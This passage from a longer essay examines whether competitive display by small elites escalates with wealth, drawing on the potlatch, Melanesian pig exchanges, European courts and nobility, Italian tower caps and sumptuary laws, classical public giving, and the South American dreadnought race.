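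Some contests became destructive. At oil feasts, hosts poured fish oil on the fire until it scorched their guests' clothes. A guest who thought he had given a greater feast might try to "put out the fire" by throwing on blankets, coppers and even canoes, and the host then had to answer in kind.

### How the gifts multiplied

Helen Codere's *Fighting with Property* (1950) is the classic history of the potlatch's growth. She found that distributions for the same purpose had once varied little in size. They became larger and more frequent after 1849, when the Hudson's Bay Company opened a trading post at Fort Rupert, in Kwakwaka'wakw territory. She called the years from 1849 to 1921 the Potlatch period, according to ABC BookWorld, a reference site on British Columbian authors.

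Individual records suggest how much the gifts grew. In one marriage of the late eighteenth century, the bride's father gave the groom just over 300 animal skins, along with six slaves, a copper and two major titles. *1889, BC* (2023) reprints a newspaper notice announcing a potlatch at Fort Rupert with 6,600 blankets, 300 pairs of silver bracelets and 40 large canoes, worth $10,000 in all. The notice lists about 20 times as many blankets as there were skins in the earlier gift. The effort needed to assemble the gifts rose by less than that, because someone had to hunt and prepare every skin, whereas a chief could buy blankets. The notice appeared before the event, and its figures may be exaggerated.

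By the early twentieth century, hosts were also giving away sewing machines, billiard tables and phonographs. A mocking press report from 1914, reprinted in *1914* (2022), describes a potlatch to which Peter Cesaholis of Kingcome Inlet invited all the neighbouring tribes. Besides the usual blankets and flour, he gave away scores of mirrors, dressers and saucepans, and some gramophones. In December 1921 Dan Cranmer held what was apparently the largest potlatch ever recorded on the central coast, according to the legal magazine *The Advocate*. Wasserman says that 300 to 400 people came, when the Kwakwaka'wakw numbered little more than a thousand.

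Researchers have proposed three main causes, and the first is wealth. The Kwakwaka'wakw earned money from the fur trade and later from logging, fishing and canneries. Mauzé and colleagues argue that the old prestige goods had been valuable because they took so much time and skill to make. Once hosts could buy their gifts, they had to give more of them, give them more often, and keep finding new kinds.

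In *Kwakwaka'wakw Blankets* (2019), William Wasdon, a member of the 'Namgis Nation, explains that chiefs and their families once wore sea otter, lesser aristocrats wore furs such as mountain goat or bear, and commoners wore cedar bark. A single blanket showed its wearer's status. The later woollen blankets were all alike, so a chief could stand out only by giving away more of them. Mass production made the gifts cheaper, but it probably also encouraged rivals to compete in quantity, which has no obvious limit.

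The second cause is that disease left seats empty. Mauzé and colleagues put the population at 7,000 to 8,000 in 1835, about a quarter of that in 1885 and about 1,000 in 1924. With 658 seats, there was one for every 11 or 12 people in 1835, one for every three in 1885 and one for every one and a half in 1924.

Rivalry grew even though there were more seats to go round, because the old rules about who could hold them broke down. Nobles tried to keep seats in their own hands by holding several at once or giving them to young boys. Newly rich people without a strong hereditary claim tried to win seats with lavish gifts. A potlatch had previously confirmed an inherited seat, but now it could be a way to gain one.

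A new order of nobles, the Eagles, also appeared in about the 1860s and received their gifts before everyone else. Mauzé and colleagues suggest that the newly rich may have created the order to challenge the chiefs, or that the chiefs may have created it to control the newly rich. Tarko's theory of status contests predicts that new hierarchies will relieve the pressure on old ones. The Eagles do not seem to have had this effect, perhaps because their places were above the old first place instead of beside it.

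The third proposed cause is peace between the tribes, which the colonial government imposed with gunboats in the early 1860s. Codere argued that potlatches replaced warfare, and quoted the Kwakwaka'wakw's own phrase about fighting "with property" instead of "with weapons". War had also been a source of slaves and titles, since a warrior who killed a noble could claim his names. But Risdale dates the start of the more intense contests to about 1849, more than a decade before the gunboats, so peace probably did not start the growth, though it may have kept it going.

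These causes are difficult to separate because they overlapped. Other peoples on the coast also traded with Europeans and lost many people to disease, but Mauzé and colleagues describe their potlatches as far less extravagant. One reason may be that four Kwakwaka'wakw tribes had settled together around Fort Rupert and had to work out how their chiefs ranked against one another.

The growth did not last, since incomes could not rise for ever. Mauzé and colleagues think that hosts began to replace some of their gifts with entries in a running account of debts. An economic depression in the 1920s and 1930s then reduced both incomes and potlatches. Demand for gifts seems to have risen and fallen with what hosts could afford, but nobody has reliable figures for the share of their wealth that they gave away.

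A Kwakwaka'wakw word for the largest distributions, *p'asa*, suggests that the share could be very high. It means "to flatten", as with an empty basket, and Mauzé and colleagues think it evoked a host who had emptied his house. Such a host still had his names and fishing grounds, and he could expect gifts when others held potlatches, so even giving on this scale may not have amounted to all-absorbing demand.

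### How much of it was rivalry

In 1934 the anthropologist Ruth Benedict portrayed the Kwakwaka'wakw as obsessed with shaming their rivals. Graeber considers this a vast exaggeration. He relies largely on Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer, who re-examined the Kwakwaka'wakw potlatch in 1967 and argued that serious contests of destruction were rare. They described "fictitious rivalries", in which two chiefs kept up a quarrel that no longer mattered to anyone. One might destroy a canoe and the other a minor copper, mainly to entertain the guests.

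The evidence for fiercer contests has weaknesses. Boas spent about two and a half years in total among the Kwakwaka'wakw and saw few potlatches himself. He relied on George Hunt, the son of a Tlingit mother and an English father, who collected family histories and chiefs' speeches for him. Graeber points out that these texts present the views of male aristocrats who were trying to defend their position against commoners. These men had good reason to boast about how much they and their ancestors had given away.

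Even so, the large potlatches of the late nineteenth century did take place, and the critics have a stronger case about earlier times. Mauzé and colleagues doubt that chiefs competed for positions by outgiving each other before colonial rule, except in rare cases, and are not certain that they did so even then. If they are right, people can care intensely about rank for generations without an escalating contest, as long as they accept the rules that assign it.

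Other scholars have argued that the potlatch served practical needs. Wayne Suttles, who studied the neighbouring Coast Salish, saw it as insurance, and Stuart Piddocke applied the idea to the Kwakwaka'wakw. The supply of salmon and other foods varied from year to year, so a group with plenty could help one that was short and expect help later. On this view, the wish for prestige mattered mainly because it kept people giving. Insurance may explain gifts of food, and of blankets that people could exchange for food, but it hardly explains gifts of billiard tables. The need for insurance should also level off once people are safe from hunger, whereas the distributions grew as people became richer.

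The gifts may also have protected property. R. Brian Ferguson, whom Mauzé and colleagues cite, argued that they helped prevent conflict over access to resources. The economist D. Bruce Johnsen similarly argued in 1986 that neighbours who received a share of a group's wealth had less reason to invade its salmon streams. If this was the main purpose, secure property rights should have ended most of the spending. Potlatches continued to grow after the wars stopped, which counts against this explanation, although peace did not settle every dispute over ownership.

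A third possibility is that the gifts were a costly signal, meaning a display that others believe because a weaker group could not afford it. A chief who gave away thousands of blankets proved that he had loyal kin and good credit, which would impress possible allies, lenders and in-laws. This explanation fits the escalation better than insurance does, because when everyone becomes richer, a chief has to give more to make the same impression. Rivals could therefore have kept raising their gifts even if they did not care about rank for its own sake.

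### Pigs, shells and the sweet potato

The moka of Mount Hagen, in which men gave one another live pigs and pearl shells, was more openly a contest of increasing gifts. A man who returned exactly what he had received paid his debt but gained no prestige. To gain prestige he had to return more, and the extra, also called moka, put his partner in debt to him. If two men took turns and each gave back half as much again as he had received, a first gift of 10 pigs would lead to a return of 15, then 23, and more than 570 by the tenth return.

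The men who did best at moka were known as big men. They held no office and could not give orders, so they had to persuade their followers to raise pigs and lend them out. Big men gave mainly to other big men, because a poor partner could not repay more than he had received. The most ambitious givers therefore competed with a small number of equals, much as members of a small elite do.

The amount of land and the number of pigs that followers could look after set a limit on these contests. Women did much of the gardening and pig-keeping, so people who were not competing bore a large part of the burden. A big man lost when he could no longer repay more than he had received. But the winner suffered too, because he had been counting on that repayment to reward his own followers. His network often began to break up, and other big men took over.

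Money and imported goods became part of the moka, as they had of the potlatch. A film from the 1970s follows a big man named Ongka as he prepares a gift of 600 pigs, eight cows, 12 cassowaries, a truck and 10,000 Australian dollars. He succeeded on his third attempt.

The history of pearl shells at Mount Hagen is a good test of whether plenty calms such rivalry. Shells had been scarce so far from the sea, and big men had controlled the supply. From the 1930s, Australians flew in large numbers of shells to pay for food and labour. Andrew Strathern, who described the system in *The Rope of Moka* (1971), found that many more men could then take part and that givers needed more shells to make an impression. Plenty gradually reduced the value of shells and ended the demand for them, but the rivalry continued with other gifts, above all money.

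The Enga, who live to the west of Mount Hagen, had a larger system, called the tee, that linked many clans in a chain. People sent small pigs, shells and other goods along the chain in one direction, and larger numbers of live pigs later came back in the other. A man in the middle could give to his partners only after others had given to him, so the system depended on trust between people who might never meet.

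Polly Wiessner and Akii Tumu, himself an Enga, reconstructed the history of the tee from oral traditions in *Historical Vines* (1998). Their history begins with the sweet potato, which reached the highlands a few centuries ago. It grows on higher and poorer land than taro, the older crop, and pigs thrive on it. In their account, leaders kept competing despite the surplus, and much of it went into raising pigs for exchanges, ceremonies and war-related payments. The tee grew from a way of financing trade into a vast network.

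Some of that growth had causes other than vanity. The Enga gave pigs to compensate the families of men killed in war and to reward allies, so a leader with more pigs could secure more peace and support. The population also grew, which would have made the exchanges larger even if each person had given no more than before. The sweet potato case is good evidence that a surplus can support competitive giving, but weaker evidence that such giving takes a rising share of what people have.

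### Who received the wealth

Unlike towers and monuments, gifts remain in use. If the same 1,000 blankets pass through five potlatches, the hosts give away 5,000 blankets in total without using any up. The recorded totals therefore overstate how much labour and material the contests consumed.

Mauzé and colleagues conclude, however, that guest chiefs and their close followers kept most of the prestige goods, while commoners received little but food. Hunt reported that members of a numaym did not expect their chief to return their contributions. A large potlatch could thus move wealth from the host's own people, including the poorer ones, to the nobles of another group. In the contest model, outsiders gained when rivals competed by giving because the gifts went to a good cause. Chiefs gave most to the people whose recognition they wanted, whereas rich citizens of Greek and Roman cities often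 gave to a wider public.

The need for recognition also made potlatches hard to hide. Canada banned them from 1884 to 1951, which amounted to a cap imposed by outsiders, but enforcement was weak for decades. Cranmer held his potlatch on an island out of sight of the police, and his helpers shipped the gifts there at night. But he needed witnesses, and two Indigenous informants told the authorities what had happened. *Banned Practice* (Willmore, 2022) collects newspaper reports from 1922, including one about 23 people going to prison.

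Mauzé and colleagues say that the ban also turned giving a potlatch into an act of resistance, and potlatches are still important to the peoples of the coast. A cap that rivals had agreed among themselves might have worked better, because they could have kept to it without giving up their law and identity.

Chiefs and big men depended on other people at every stage. Kin or followers produced the goods, partners gave credit, and guests decided whether a gift had earned its giver a name. All of them could hold a leader back by refusing to help, and he had to share his wealth to keep their support. Someone rich enough to produce whatever he wanted without anyone else's labour or credit would be free of these limits. He might still want his few rivals to admire him, but he could impress them with a monument as easily as with a gift, and people outside the contest could not put pressure on him.

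Members of a small ruling elite might also face less pressure to compete. Much of the potlatch's growth came from newcomers competing for vacant seats in the ranking. Two or three rivals who had settled their ranking and could keep everyone else out would have no vacant seats and no newcomers.

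## Courts, noble families and city oligarchies

The leading families of European courts and cities could rely on land and offices for generations, and they often controlled who could join them. The accounts, laws and buildings they left give some idea of whether their display grew with their wealth and what happened when someone limited that display.

### Versailles and the duty to spend

In *The Court Society* (1969), a study of Versailles, the sociologist Norbert Elias argued that rank, not income, determined what a noble had to spend on his house, servants and clothes. As Kirkus Reviews summarises the point, a duke's house had to look like a duke's and not be mistaken for a count's. A merchant whose income fell could cut his spending and gain a name for prudence, but a duke who did the same stopped looking like a duke and risked no longer being treated as one. Elias retells a story about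 the Duke of Richelieu, who gave his son a purse of money to teach him to spend like a great lord. When the boy brought some of it back, his father threw the purse out of the window.

Louis XIV, who reigned from 1643 to 1715, gained from this rivalry. He handed out the pensions, offices and gifts, so nobles had to attend him. *From Week 3*, a set of University of Oregon course notes on Elias, explains that life at court was ruinously expensive, which made nobles still more dependent on his favour. Some of the families that had fought the crown in the civil wars of 1648 to 1653 now competed for honours such as holding the candlestick while the king undressed. But Elias thought the king was trapped too, presumably because his favours would lose their value if he dropped the ceremony around them.

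Elias did not think all elites face this pressure. According to *Ostentation in Comparative Perspective*, he criticised Veblen for judging other societies by the standards of his own, and argued that people in industrial societies can keep great prestige without costly display.

Spending of this kind differs from the contests in the models because a rank that prescribes a style of life sets a target for spending. A poor duke cannot safely spend less, but a rich one can meet the target and stop, so display takes a smaller share of his wealth as he grows richer. Demand is unending only if dukes also try to outdo one another and so keep raising the target.

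The Dutch historian Jeroen Duindam attacked Elias's account in *Myths of Power* (1995). According to Martin Dinges's 1996 review, *Jeroen Duindam, Myths of Power*, Duindam considers Elias's argument circular because it treats the nobles' weakness as both the cause and the result of court life. He also objects that Elias relied heavily on the memoirs of the Duke of Saint-Simon, who belonged to a frustrated faction. Above all, he argues that Elias underrated pedigree. Ancestry remained the basis of rank, and Louis respected it, so courtiers could rise or fall much less than Elias supposed. If Duindam is right, a noble could not buy a much higher rank with a grander house, just as a Kwakwaka'wakw chief could not originally reach the top by generosity alone.

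Duindam later compared the archives of Versailles with those of the Habsburg court in Vienna. In France, a small group of families held the highest court offices from the later seventeenth century until the Revolution. They had paid so much for these posts that the king could hardly dismiss them, and sons usually secured the succession while their fathers were alive. The families also chose many of the staff below them. Louis cut the number of noble posts, which had multiplied during the turmoil of the 1650s, rather than packing the court with nobles to ruin them.

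The posts paid well. Around 1680 the grand master of the household received 3,600 livres a year in wages and 56,800 in extras. The great chamberlain received 27,200 in all, a return of 3.4 per cent on an office valued at about 800,000 in financial transactions. French law allowed 5 per cent on loans, so his family was probably also paying for honour, access to the king or influence over appointments. The first steward's post returned 7 to 11 per cent, so not every office carried such a premium.

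Disputes over precedence were fiercer at Versailles than in Vienna. Courtiers at Versailles were secure enough to risk the king's anger, and conflicts were common at every level. In Vienna, the emperor could replace his courtiers, and no family had a right to a post. The comparison is evidence against the idea that rulers with that much control set their nobles against one another. In Vienna, the date of appointment largely settled who went first among councillors and among chamberlains. This may have reduced disputes, since research by Garcia and colleagues suggests that people near the top compete less once they know for certain who ranks higher.

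The French crown's accounts also cast doubt on the idea that display grew without limit. The court cost an average of 8.4 million livres a year between 1600 and 1656 and 18.8 million between 1662 and 1695, though the livre lost some of its silver in between. In 1685, during the great works at Versailles, building alone took 15.3 million, half of that year's total, but in 1693, in the middle of a war, it took less than 1.5 million. Kings competed with one another through their courts, but they put armies first when they had to choose. Court spending in the seventeenth century averaged perhaps 14 to 18 per cent of all state spending in France and the Habsburg lands, but the share could fall below 5 per cent in wartime and approach 40 per cent in the first years of peace. In the eighteenth century, Habsburg court spending rose more slowly than the state's budget.

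These accounts record what the crown paid, not what nobles owed, so they can't show how much noble debt came from court life. They do cast doubt on the simplest version of Elias's argument. Pensions averaged 4.8 million livres a year in the later period, and the families with the most costly positions at Versailles also received some of the largest rewards. Nobles content with land and local influence could stay away. Court life was probably most dangerous for nobles who spent heavily hoping for an office they never got.

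### The English peerage and its debts

England had only about 60 peers under Elizabeth I. In *The crisis of the aristocracy, 1558-1641* (1965), the historian Lawrence Stone argued that overspending and land sales led these families into a crisis that helped to make the Civil War possible. *Lawrence Stone*, Éva Fodor's Hungarian summary of the book, describes a vicious circle in which peers overspent to maintain their rank, fell into debt and sold land. The sales let new families rise, which made everyone less sure of their position, so they competed harder and spent more. By Stone's count, the land in peers' hands shrank by a quarter between 1558 and 1602 and by another fifth by 1640.

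Some of the spending was hardly voluntary. Elizabeth toured the country and expected her richer subjects to entertain her. The Earl of Lincoln pleaded illness and fled when he heard she was coming, and his servants refused to let her into his house at Chelsea. She was so angry that she insisted on dining there anyway. Her minister Robert Cecil arranged a lavish feast to placate her and left the earl to pay.

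The crown rewarded such loyalty very unequally. Fodor reports that about a third of 342 peers received major gifts, and nine of them received 45 per cent of the total value. Peers usually spent the gifts on greater splendour instead of investing them. Others ruined themselves in London looking for a patron who could get them a profitable post.

Great houses were the most expensive form of display. The Earl of Suffolk built Audley End in Essex in the early seventeenth century for £100,000, according to *Gentlemen and shopkeepers*, a study of country houses and their suppliers. That was more than 30 times an average peer's annual income from land in 1602. But Suffolk was far from an average peer, as he became lord treasurer and a court later convicted him of corruption. Another family built Holkham Hall in the mid-eighteenth century for a little over £90,000. Two houses are a tiny sample, but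 they give no sign that the grandest houses became more expensive every time landed wealth increased.

Funerals also displayed rank. Officers called heralds organised processions in which mourners carried the dead person's arms, and the size and shape of a banner showed a peer's rank. The Heraldry Society's *The Heraldic Funeral* counts at least 45 such funerals in one diarist's record of 1559. Elizabeth and her chief minister, Lord Burghley, supported them, so the government was encouraging display rather than limiting it. The funerals still declined in the seventeenth century, because families disliked the cost and the Reformation had removed the funeral mass, in which presenting a man's helmet and sword was supposed to help his soul. Members of an elite can evidently give up an expensive custom without a law forcing them to, if it stops meaning much to them.

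At the start of the seventeenth century, seventeen peers owed over £150,000 and had sold land worth over £173,000, as J. H. Hexter noted in *The English Aristocracy, Its Crises, and the English Revolution, 1558-1660* (1968). The whole peerage collected about £140,000 a year in rent. *The Debt Society*, in First Things, quotes the historian Mark Greengrass's estimate that by 1642 peers had a combined income of about £730,000 and owed twice as much. At 8 per cent, then the legal maximum, interest would have taken about 16 per cent of their income, which was a heavy burden but one most families could bear.

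Critics soon questioned whether there had been a general crisis. In the notes to his article, Hexter used Stone's own tables to show that the typical peer was in the same band of real income in 1602 as in 1559, and that only four families had dropped more than one band. Christopher Thompson (2024), in *1983 seminar paper on Lawrence Stone, The Crisis of the Aristocracy 1558-1641*, objected to Stone's starting date and extended the figures back to 1534, before the crown seized the monasteries' land and passed much of it to the nobility.

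| Year | Peers | Average income from land | The same at 1559 prices | Manors per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1534 | 54 | £921 | £1,535 | 31 |
| 1559 | 63 | £2,140 | £2,140 | 54 |
| 1602 | 58 | £3,020 | £1,690 | 39 |
| 1641 | 121 | £4,170–5,200 | £1,904–2,360 | 25 |

Real income fell by about a fifth between 1559 and 1602, but it fell from an unusual peak, and in 1602 it was still higher than in 1534. Thompson therefore compared the crisis to an optical illusion. The manor figures are less reliable, because manors varied greatly in value and he had to estimate the number for 1534. Another historian, F. M. L. Thompson, concluded in his introduction to Tawney's *The economic advance of the squirearchy in the two generations* (1937) that Stone had not shown a general financial crisis.

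Extravagance was only one cause of the peers' troubles. According to a 1966 review in The New York Review of Books, Stone blamed a mixture of "sterility and stupidity", since families without sons often lost their land when daughters married. Dowries and inflation did further damage. Still, extravagance ruined some families. The de Veres, earls of Oxford, may have had the highest landed income in the country in 1558, and Thompson agrees that the 17th earl's extravagance brought them down.

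Spending on display may therefore have outrun income for a minority of peers, but there is no good evidence that it did so for the peerage as a whole. Land sales slowed after about 1620, when rents had been rising for a generation. Fodor says that Stone credited Puritan morality for this, though higher rents would have helped whatever the peers believed. If peers had spent every gain in income on display, their land sales should not have slowed as rents rose. The episode is better evidence that people struggle to cut their spending when their income no longer matches their rank than that they spend without limit as they grow richer.

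James I and his favourite, the Duke of Buckingham, sold titles in large numbers, and the peerage doubled in size between 1602 and 1641. Many of the new peers could not afford to live like lords without help from the crown. A title keeps its value only if the seller keeps it scarce, and the price of a baronetcy, a hereditary title below the peerage, slumped in the 1620s. Many men would not take a knighthood at any price, though Hexter points out that the price of peerages held up better.

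### Towers and the laws that shortened them

The leading families in the self-governing cities of medieval Italy had no king above them. From the eleventh century they built stone towers, often several in the same street. Bologna may have had 80 to 100. Two still stand together in its centre, and the taller, the Asinelli tower, is 97 metres high.

A tower's height brought both prestige and a military advantage. Families fought in the streets, and men on a higher tower could drop stones on a lower one. Groups of families often shared the cost of a tower and took refuge in it together. A family that built higher than its neighbour may have wanted safety, rank or both, and in either case its neighbour had a reason to respond.

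Around 1090, Bishop Daibert of Pisa, arbitrating with several leading citizens, set one of the earliest known caps on tower height. He limited most towers to 36 braccia, or about 21 metres, and had the citizens swear to keep the limit. This is close to the kind of agreement a small elite might negotiate for itself, with a respected outsider setting the terms.

Florence took a harsher approach after merchants and craftsmen won power from the noble factions in 1250. According to the chronicler Giovanni Villani, the new government ordered the owners of towers as high as 120 braccia (about 70 metres) to cut them down to 50 braccia, and used the stone to build a city wall. The cap worked because the government had just defeated the nobles who had to obey it. But it didn't limit the number of towers. When a noble faction regained the city in 1260, it wrecked about 85 towers belonging to its opponents.

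In 1255 the small Tuscan town of San Gimignano banned private towers taller than the one used by its chief magistrate. According to local tradition, the Salvucci family responded by building two towers side by side. The story may be embellished, but it illustrates how a limit on one measure, such as height, leaves rivals free to compete on another, such as number.

As city governments grew stronger, private towers lost their military value, and rich families turned to palaces and chapels. In Florence, Filippo Strozzi began a palace in 1489 that was larger than the Medici's. But living among near-equals could also encourage restraint. The sixteenth-century biographer Giorgio Vasari says that Cosimo de' Medici rejected a palace design by the architect Brunelleschi because it was too magnificent and would arouse envy. Cosimo was already the most powerful man in the city, and an alliance against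 him was a greater danger than a rival's bigger house.

### Laws against luxury

Italian cities also passed sumptuary laws, which limited spending on clothes, jewellery, weddings and funerals. Catherine Kovesi Killerby, in *Sumptuary Law in Italy 1200–1500* (2002), found about 300 of them. The number suggests that the laws often failed, because cities would have had less need of new laws if people had obeyed the old ones. It may also reflect changes in fashion, since new fabrics and styles of sleeve needed new rules.

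Florence appointed officials to enforce its rules on women's dress. In a story by the fourteenth-century writer Franco Sacchetti, one of them complains that he cannot win an argument. When he stops a woman for wearing forbidden buttons, she replies that they are studs, because they have no buttonholes. Another woman tells him that her ermine is the fur of a different animal. The story is comic, but Sacchetti had held public office and knew how the city worked. Florence also sold permission to break some of the rules, which raised money but must have made forbidden clothes a clearer sign of wealth.

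In Venice, the nobles made the laws. After 1297, membership of the city's Great Council became largely hereditary. By the early sixteenth century the council had more than 2,000 members, too many to be a small elite, although a much smaller group of families dominated the top offices. The nobles had a political reason to limit luxury, because the republic depended on their treating one another as equals. In 1515 they gave permanent status to a board of magistrates responsible for controlling display.

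Dowries, the payments brides' families made to husbands, were the hardest thing to control. Fathers bid against one another for sons-in-law from the best families. In 1420 the Senate limited dowries to 1,600 ducats. It raised the limit to 3,000 in 1505 and to 4,000 in 1535, and families still paid more in secret. Prices also rose, especially in the sixteenth century, so the real increase was smaller. The cap was much harder to enforce than a limit on the height of a tower, because both sides to a marriage wanted the larger sum and could hide it.

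A dowry only moves money from one noble family to another, so it does not use up resources. But dowries still left some daughters worse off. Many fathers could afford to marry off only one daughter well, and sent the rest to convents, which asked for much less. The historian Jutta Sperling estimated that more than half of Venice's noblewomen were living in convents in 1581.

The city had more success with gondolas. Nobles decorated their boats with gilding and rich fabrics until a law of 1562 required plain ones, and gondolas are still black today. Officials could inspect gondolas on the public canals at a glance, and owners could not easily pass off gold paint as something else. The law stopped this contest but did not reduce the money nobles had for others, such as filling their palaces with paintings, and nobody knows whether total spending on display fell.

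### Giving to the city in Athens and Rome

Rich Greeks and Romans competed through gifts to the public. In classical Athens, many of these gifts were compulsory. The city assigned wealthy men public services called liturgies, such as paying for a warship or for a chorus at a festival. Athens had about 100 festival liturgies a year. A man who thought the city had chosen him unfairly could challenge a richer man to take over the duty or exchange property with him, so some people clearly wanted to avoid the honour.

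Competition encouraged some rich Athenians to give more than they had to. At the main festival of Dionysus, three rich men each paid for one playwright's tragedies, and judges ranked the results. In the contests for choruses of men and boys, sponsors represented the ten tribes of Athens, and a winner could put up a monument to his victory. In a speech Lysias wrote for him, a man on trial around 403 BC said that he had spent more than ten talents in about eight years. This was over 60,000 drachmas, when a craftsman earned about one a day. He claimed that the law had required less than a quarter of it. He was asking a jury for mercy and had good reason to exaggerate, but his appeal could work only if jurors knew that rich men did exceed the minimum.

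The public gained warships and plays from this rivalry. When Demetrius of Phalerum ruled Athens with Macedonian support from 317 to 307 BC, he probably abolished the system of private sponsors for choruses. He also limited grave markers to a few plain types, such as a column no more than three cubits (about 1.4 metres) high. Carved gravestones disappear from Athenian cemeteries at about this time, so the limit seems to have worked. The rich families could not overrule Demetrius, and gravestones are hard to hide. Later writers claim that Demetrius himself had some 360 statues in the city.

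In *Bread and Circuses* (1976), the French historian Paul Veyne studied later Greek and Roman giving, which he called euergetism, from a Greek word for doing good. He distinguished gifts that a man owed because he held office from those he made freely, but the line between them was blurred. The charter of Urso, a Roman colony in Spain, required each magistrate to spend at least 2,000 sesterces of his own money on games. Candidates often promised more to win honour, and Roman law came to treat such promises as binding.

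Veyne thought that the rich gave because they wanted to express their superiority and believed that governing the city was their natural role. He rejected the idea that they gave mainly to keep the poor quiet. If he was right, they partly wanted rank for its own sake. But a crowd that expected games could make life unpleasant for a magistrate who refused them, so magistrates must also have given partly to protect themselves.

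In Rome, junior magistrates called aediles organised public games, and a splendid show helped a man win higher office. Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus shared the cost of some of their entertainments in 65 BC, and Bibulus complained that Caesar got all the credit. Caesar then planned a gladiatorial show of his own. According to the biographer Suetonius, he collected so many fighters that his enemies, who feared a private army rather than waste, limited the number anyone could keep in the city.

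In 58 BC the aedile Marcus Scaurus built a temporary theatre which, according to Pliny the Elder, had 360 columns and 3,000 bronze statues. A few years later, Gaius Curio wanted to match it but lacked the money, so he built two wooden theatres on pivots, which turned with the audience aboard and joined to form an arena. Pliny disapproved of both men and may have exaggerated, but Curio's theatres show how a poorer rival can compete by being more inventive.

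Rivalry in giving can do outsiders great harm if the rivals first take from them what they give away. Roman politicians put on shows for the public, but other people often paid for them. The politicians borrowed heavily to win office and then recovered the money by governing provinces, where some extorted it from the inhabitants.

The contest in Rome ended when the emperor Augustus won it. In 22 BC he forbade the magistrates in charge of festivals to spend more of their own money than their colleagues did, and limited their gladiatorial shows to two a year, with no more than 120 fighters. He himself put on eight gladiatorial shows with about 10,000 fighters in all. Augustus later relaxed the rule on spending, but senators never again competed freely for the crowd's favour in the capital. Instead they made gifts to their home towns, where they did not risk outshining the emperor.

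Local rivalry was common elsewhere in the empire. In *The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire* (2009), Arjan Zuiderhoek studied gifts in the cities of what is now western Turkey. The gifts increased as the local elite grew richer in the first and second centuries AD, then declined in the third. He argues that even at their peak they took only a modest part of the elite's income. When benefactors handed out cash, councillors often received larger shares than ordinary citizens. Benefactors also favoured baths, theatres and festivals over help for the poor.

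### What ruins leave out

The historian Thucydides pointed out in the fifth century BC that a city's remains can mislead people about its power. If Sparta were deserted, he wrote, later generations would doubt from its plain buildings that it had been powerful, while the ruins of Athens would make that city seem twice as strong as it was. Spartan citizens were a ruling elite who avoided many kinds of visible luxury, so they left little behind.

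Written records have the same bias. Inscriptions record benefactors' gifts but not which rich men gave nothing. Nobles who lived within their means left fewer lawsuits and angry creditors than those who did not. Hexter points out that Stone's evidence comes disproportionately from courtiers. Peers who stayed on their estates may have behaved differently. Ruins, however, can also make an elite look more modest than it was, because some display has vanished, including feasts, fireworks and Scaurus's theatre. The safest figures come from sources that cover a whole group whether or not its members were extravagant, such as the French crown's accounts, but few of these sources record both what a family spent on display and what it could have afforded.

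## Prestige arms races between states

Arms races between states are the most expensive contests among a few rivals, but they seem to be poor evidence about status rivalry, because a government that fears attack will also buy a bigger ship when its neighbour does. Richardson's equations fit the escalation equally well whether the motive is fear or status.

### Telling rank from fear

*Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* calls a contest for standing a "prestige race" and uses the space race as its main example. Prestige races can differ from fear-driven races in what states buy, when they compete and which states join.

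These differences suggest ways to tell whether a government is arming for safety or for rank. A government that fears attack should buy whatever defends it most cheaply, such as mines and torpedo boats, even if nobody admires them. A government that wants rank should prefer the weapons other countries admire, and may neglect the crews and repairs that make them useful in war. It may also try to match the weapons of a country that poses no threat to it. An offer of equality may satisfy a government that only wants to be safe, but not one that wants to be first.

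None of these tests is conclusive. Leaders may want a famous ship because they think it will deter attackers, and they can misjudge which weapons work. Equal fleets may also leave a country with a long coast less safe than its rival.

### The South American battleship race

In 1902 Argentina and Chile ended a naval race that had grown out of a border dispute. Each promised that for five years it would not buy warships without giving the other 18 months' notice. Brazil was not part of the pact, and its fleet was in poor condition after naval revolts in the 1890s. Coffee and rubber exports were making the country richer, and in 1904 its congress approved 28 new warships, including three mid-sized battleships.

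Two years later Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and large number of heavy guns made older battleships obsolete. Brazil's government scrapped the battleships it had begun and in February 1907 ordered dreadnoughts instead. Only Britain and the United States had started building such ships before Brazil. *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* (Erhart 2019) describes how foreign newspapers found the order so implausible that they speculated about which great power would secretly receive the ships.

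| Year of order | Buyer | Battleships | Approximate size of each | Main guns on each | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Brazil | Two, with a third to follow | 19,000 tons | Twelve 12-inch | Two delivered in 1910 |
| 1910 | Argentina | Two | 27,500 tons | Twelve 12-inch | Delivered in 1914–15 |
| 1911 | Brazil | One, the delayed third ship | 27,500 tons | Fourteen 12-inch | Sold to the Ottoman Empire in 1913 |
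| 1911 | Chile | Two | 28,000 tons | Ten 14-inch | Britain took over both, and Chile bought one back in 1920 |
| 1914 | Brazil | One | 30,000 tons | Eight 15-inch | Cancelled in 1915 |

Argentina took nearly two years to approve the money for a response to Brazil's dreadnoughts. In the meantime, its foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, planned to give Brazil eight days to hand over one of the ships. According to Boveda's *Brasil inaugura la era del dreadnought*, the plan involved mobilising 50,000 reservists and capturing Rio de Janeiro if Brazil refused. The press found out, and Zeballos resigned in June 1908. Argentina ordered two larger dreadnoughts from American shipyards in 1910, with an option on a third in case Brazil went ahead with its own third ship.

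Brazil's government repeatedly changed the design of that ship. It rejected a version with ten 12-inch guns, although that version could have fired as many guns to one side as the first two ships. The historian David Topliss thought the navy minister could not justify buying a ship that looked weaker than its predecessors. The final design had fourteen guns, more than any other battleship. Chile joined the race in 1911, despite a recent earthquake and a fall in the price of nitrate, its main export.

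The naval programmes of Brazil and Argentina were expensive for countries at peace. Brazil's whole programme cost £8 million, or about a quarter of the federal government's revenue in a typical year. Erhart puts the cost of Argentina's programme at $55 million, while Boveda puts it at 32 million gold pesos, or about $31 million. Argentina's government collected very roughly $110 million a year, so the programme cost between a quarter and a half of one year's revenue. Both countries spread the cost over several years, and both programmes included smaller ships.

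Brazil's congress let the navy switch to dreadnoughts only if the programme stayed within its original budget. The navy paid for the bigger battleships by giving up armoured cruisers and some smaller vessels. Naval leaders preferred the most admired type of ship, but their choice doesn't show that Brazil would spend without limit to have it.

### Who wanted rank, and who wanted safety

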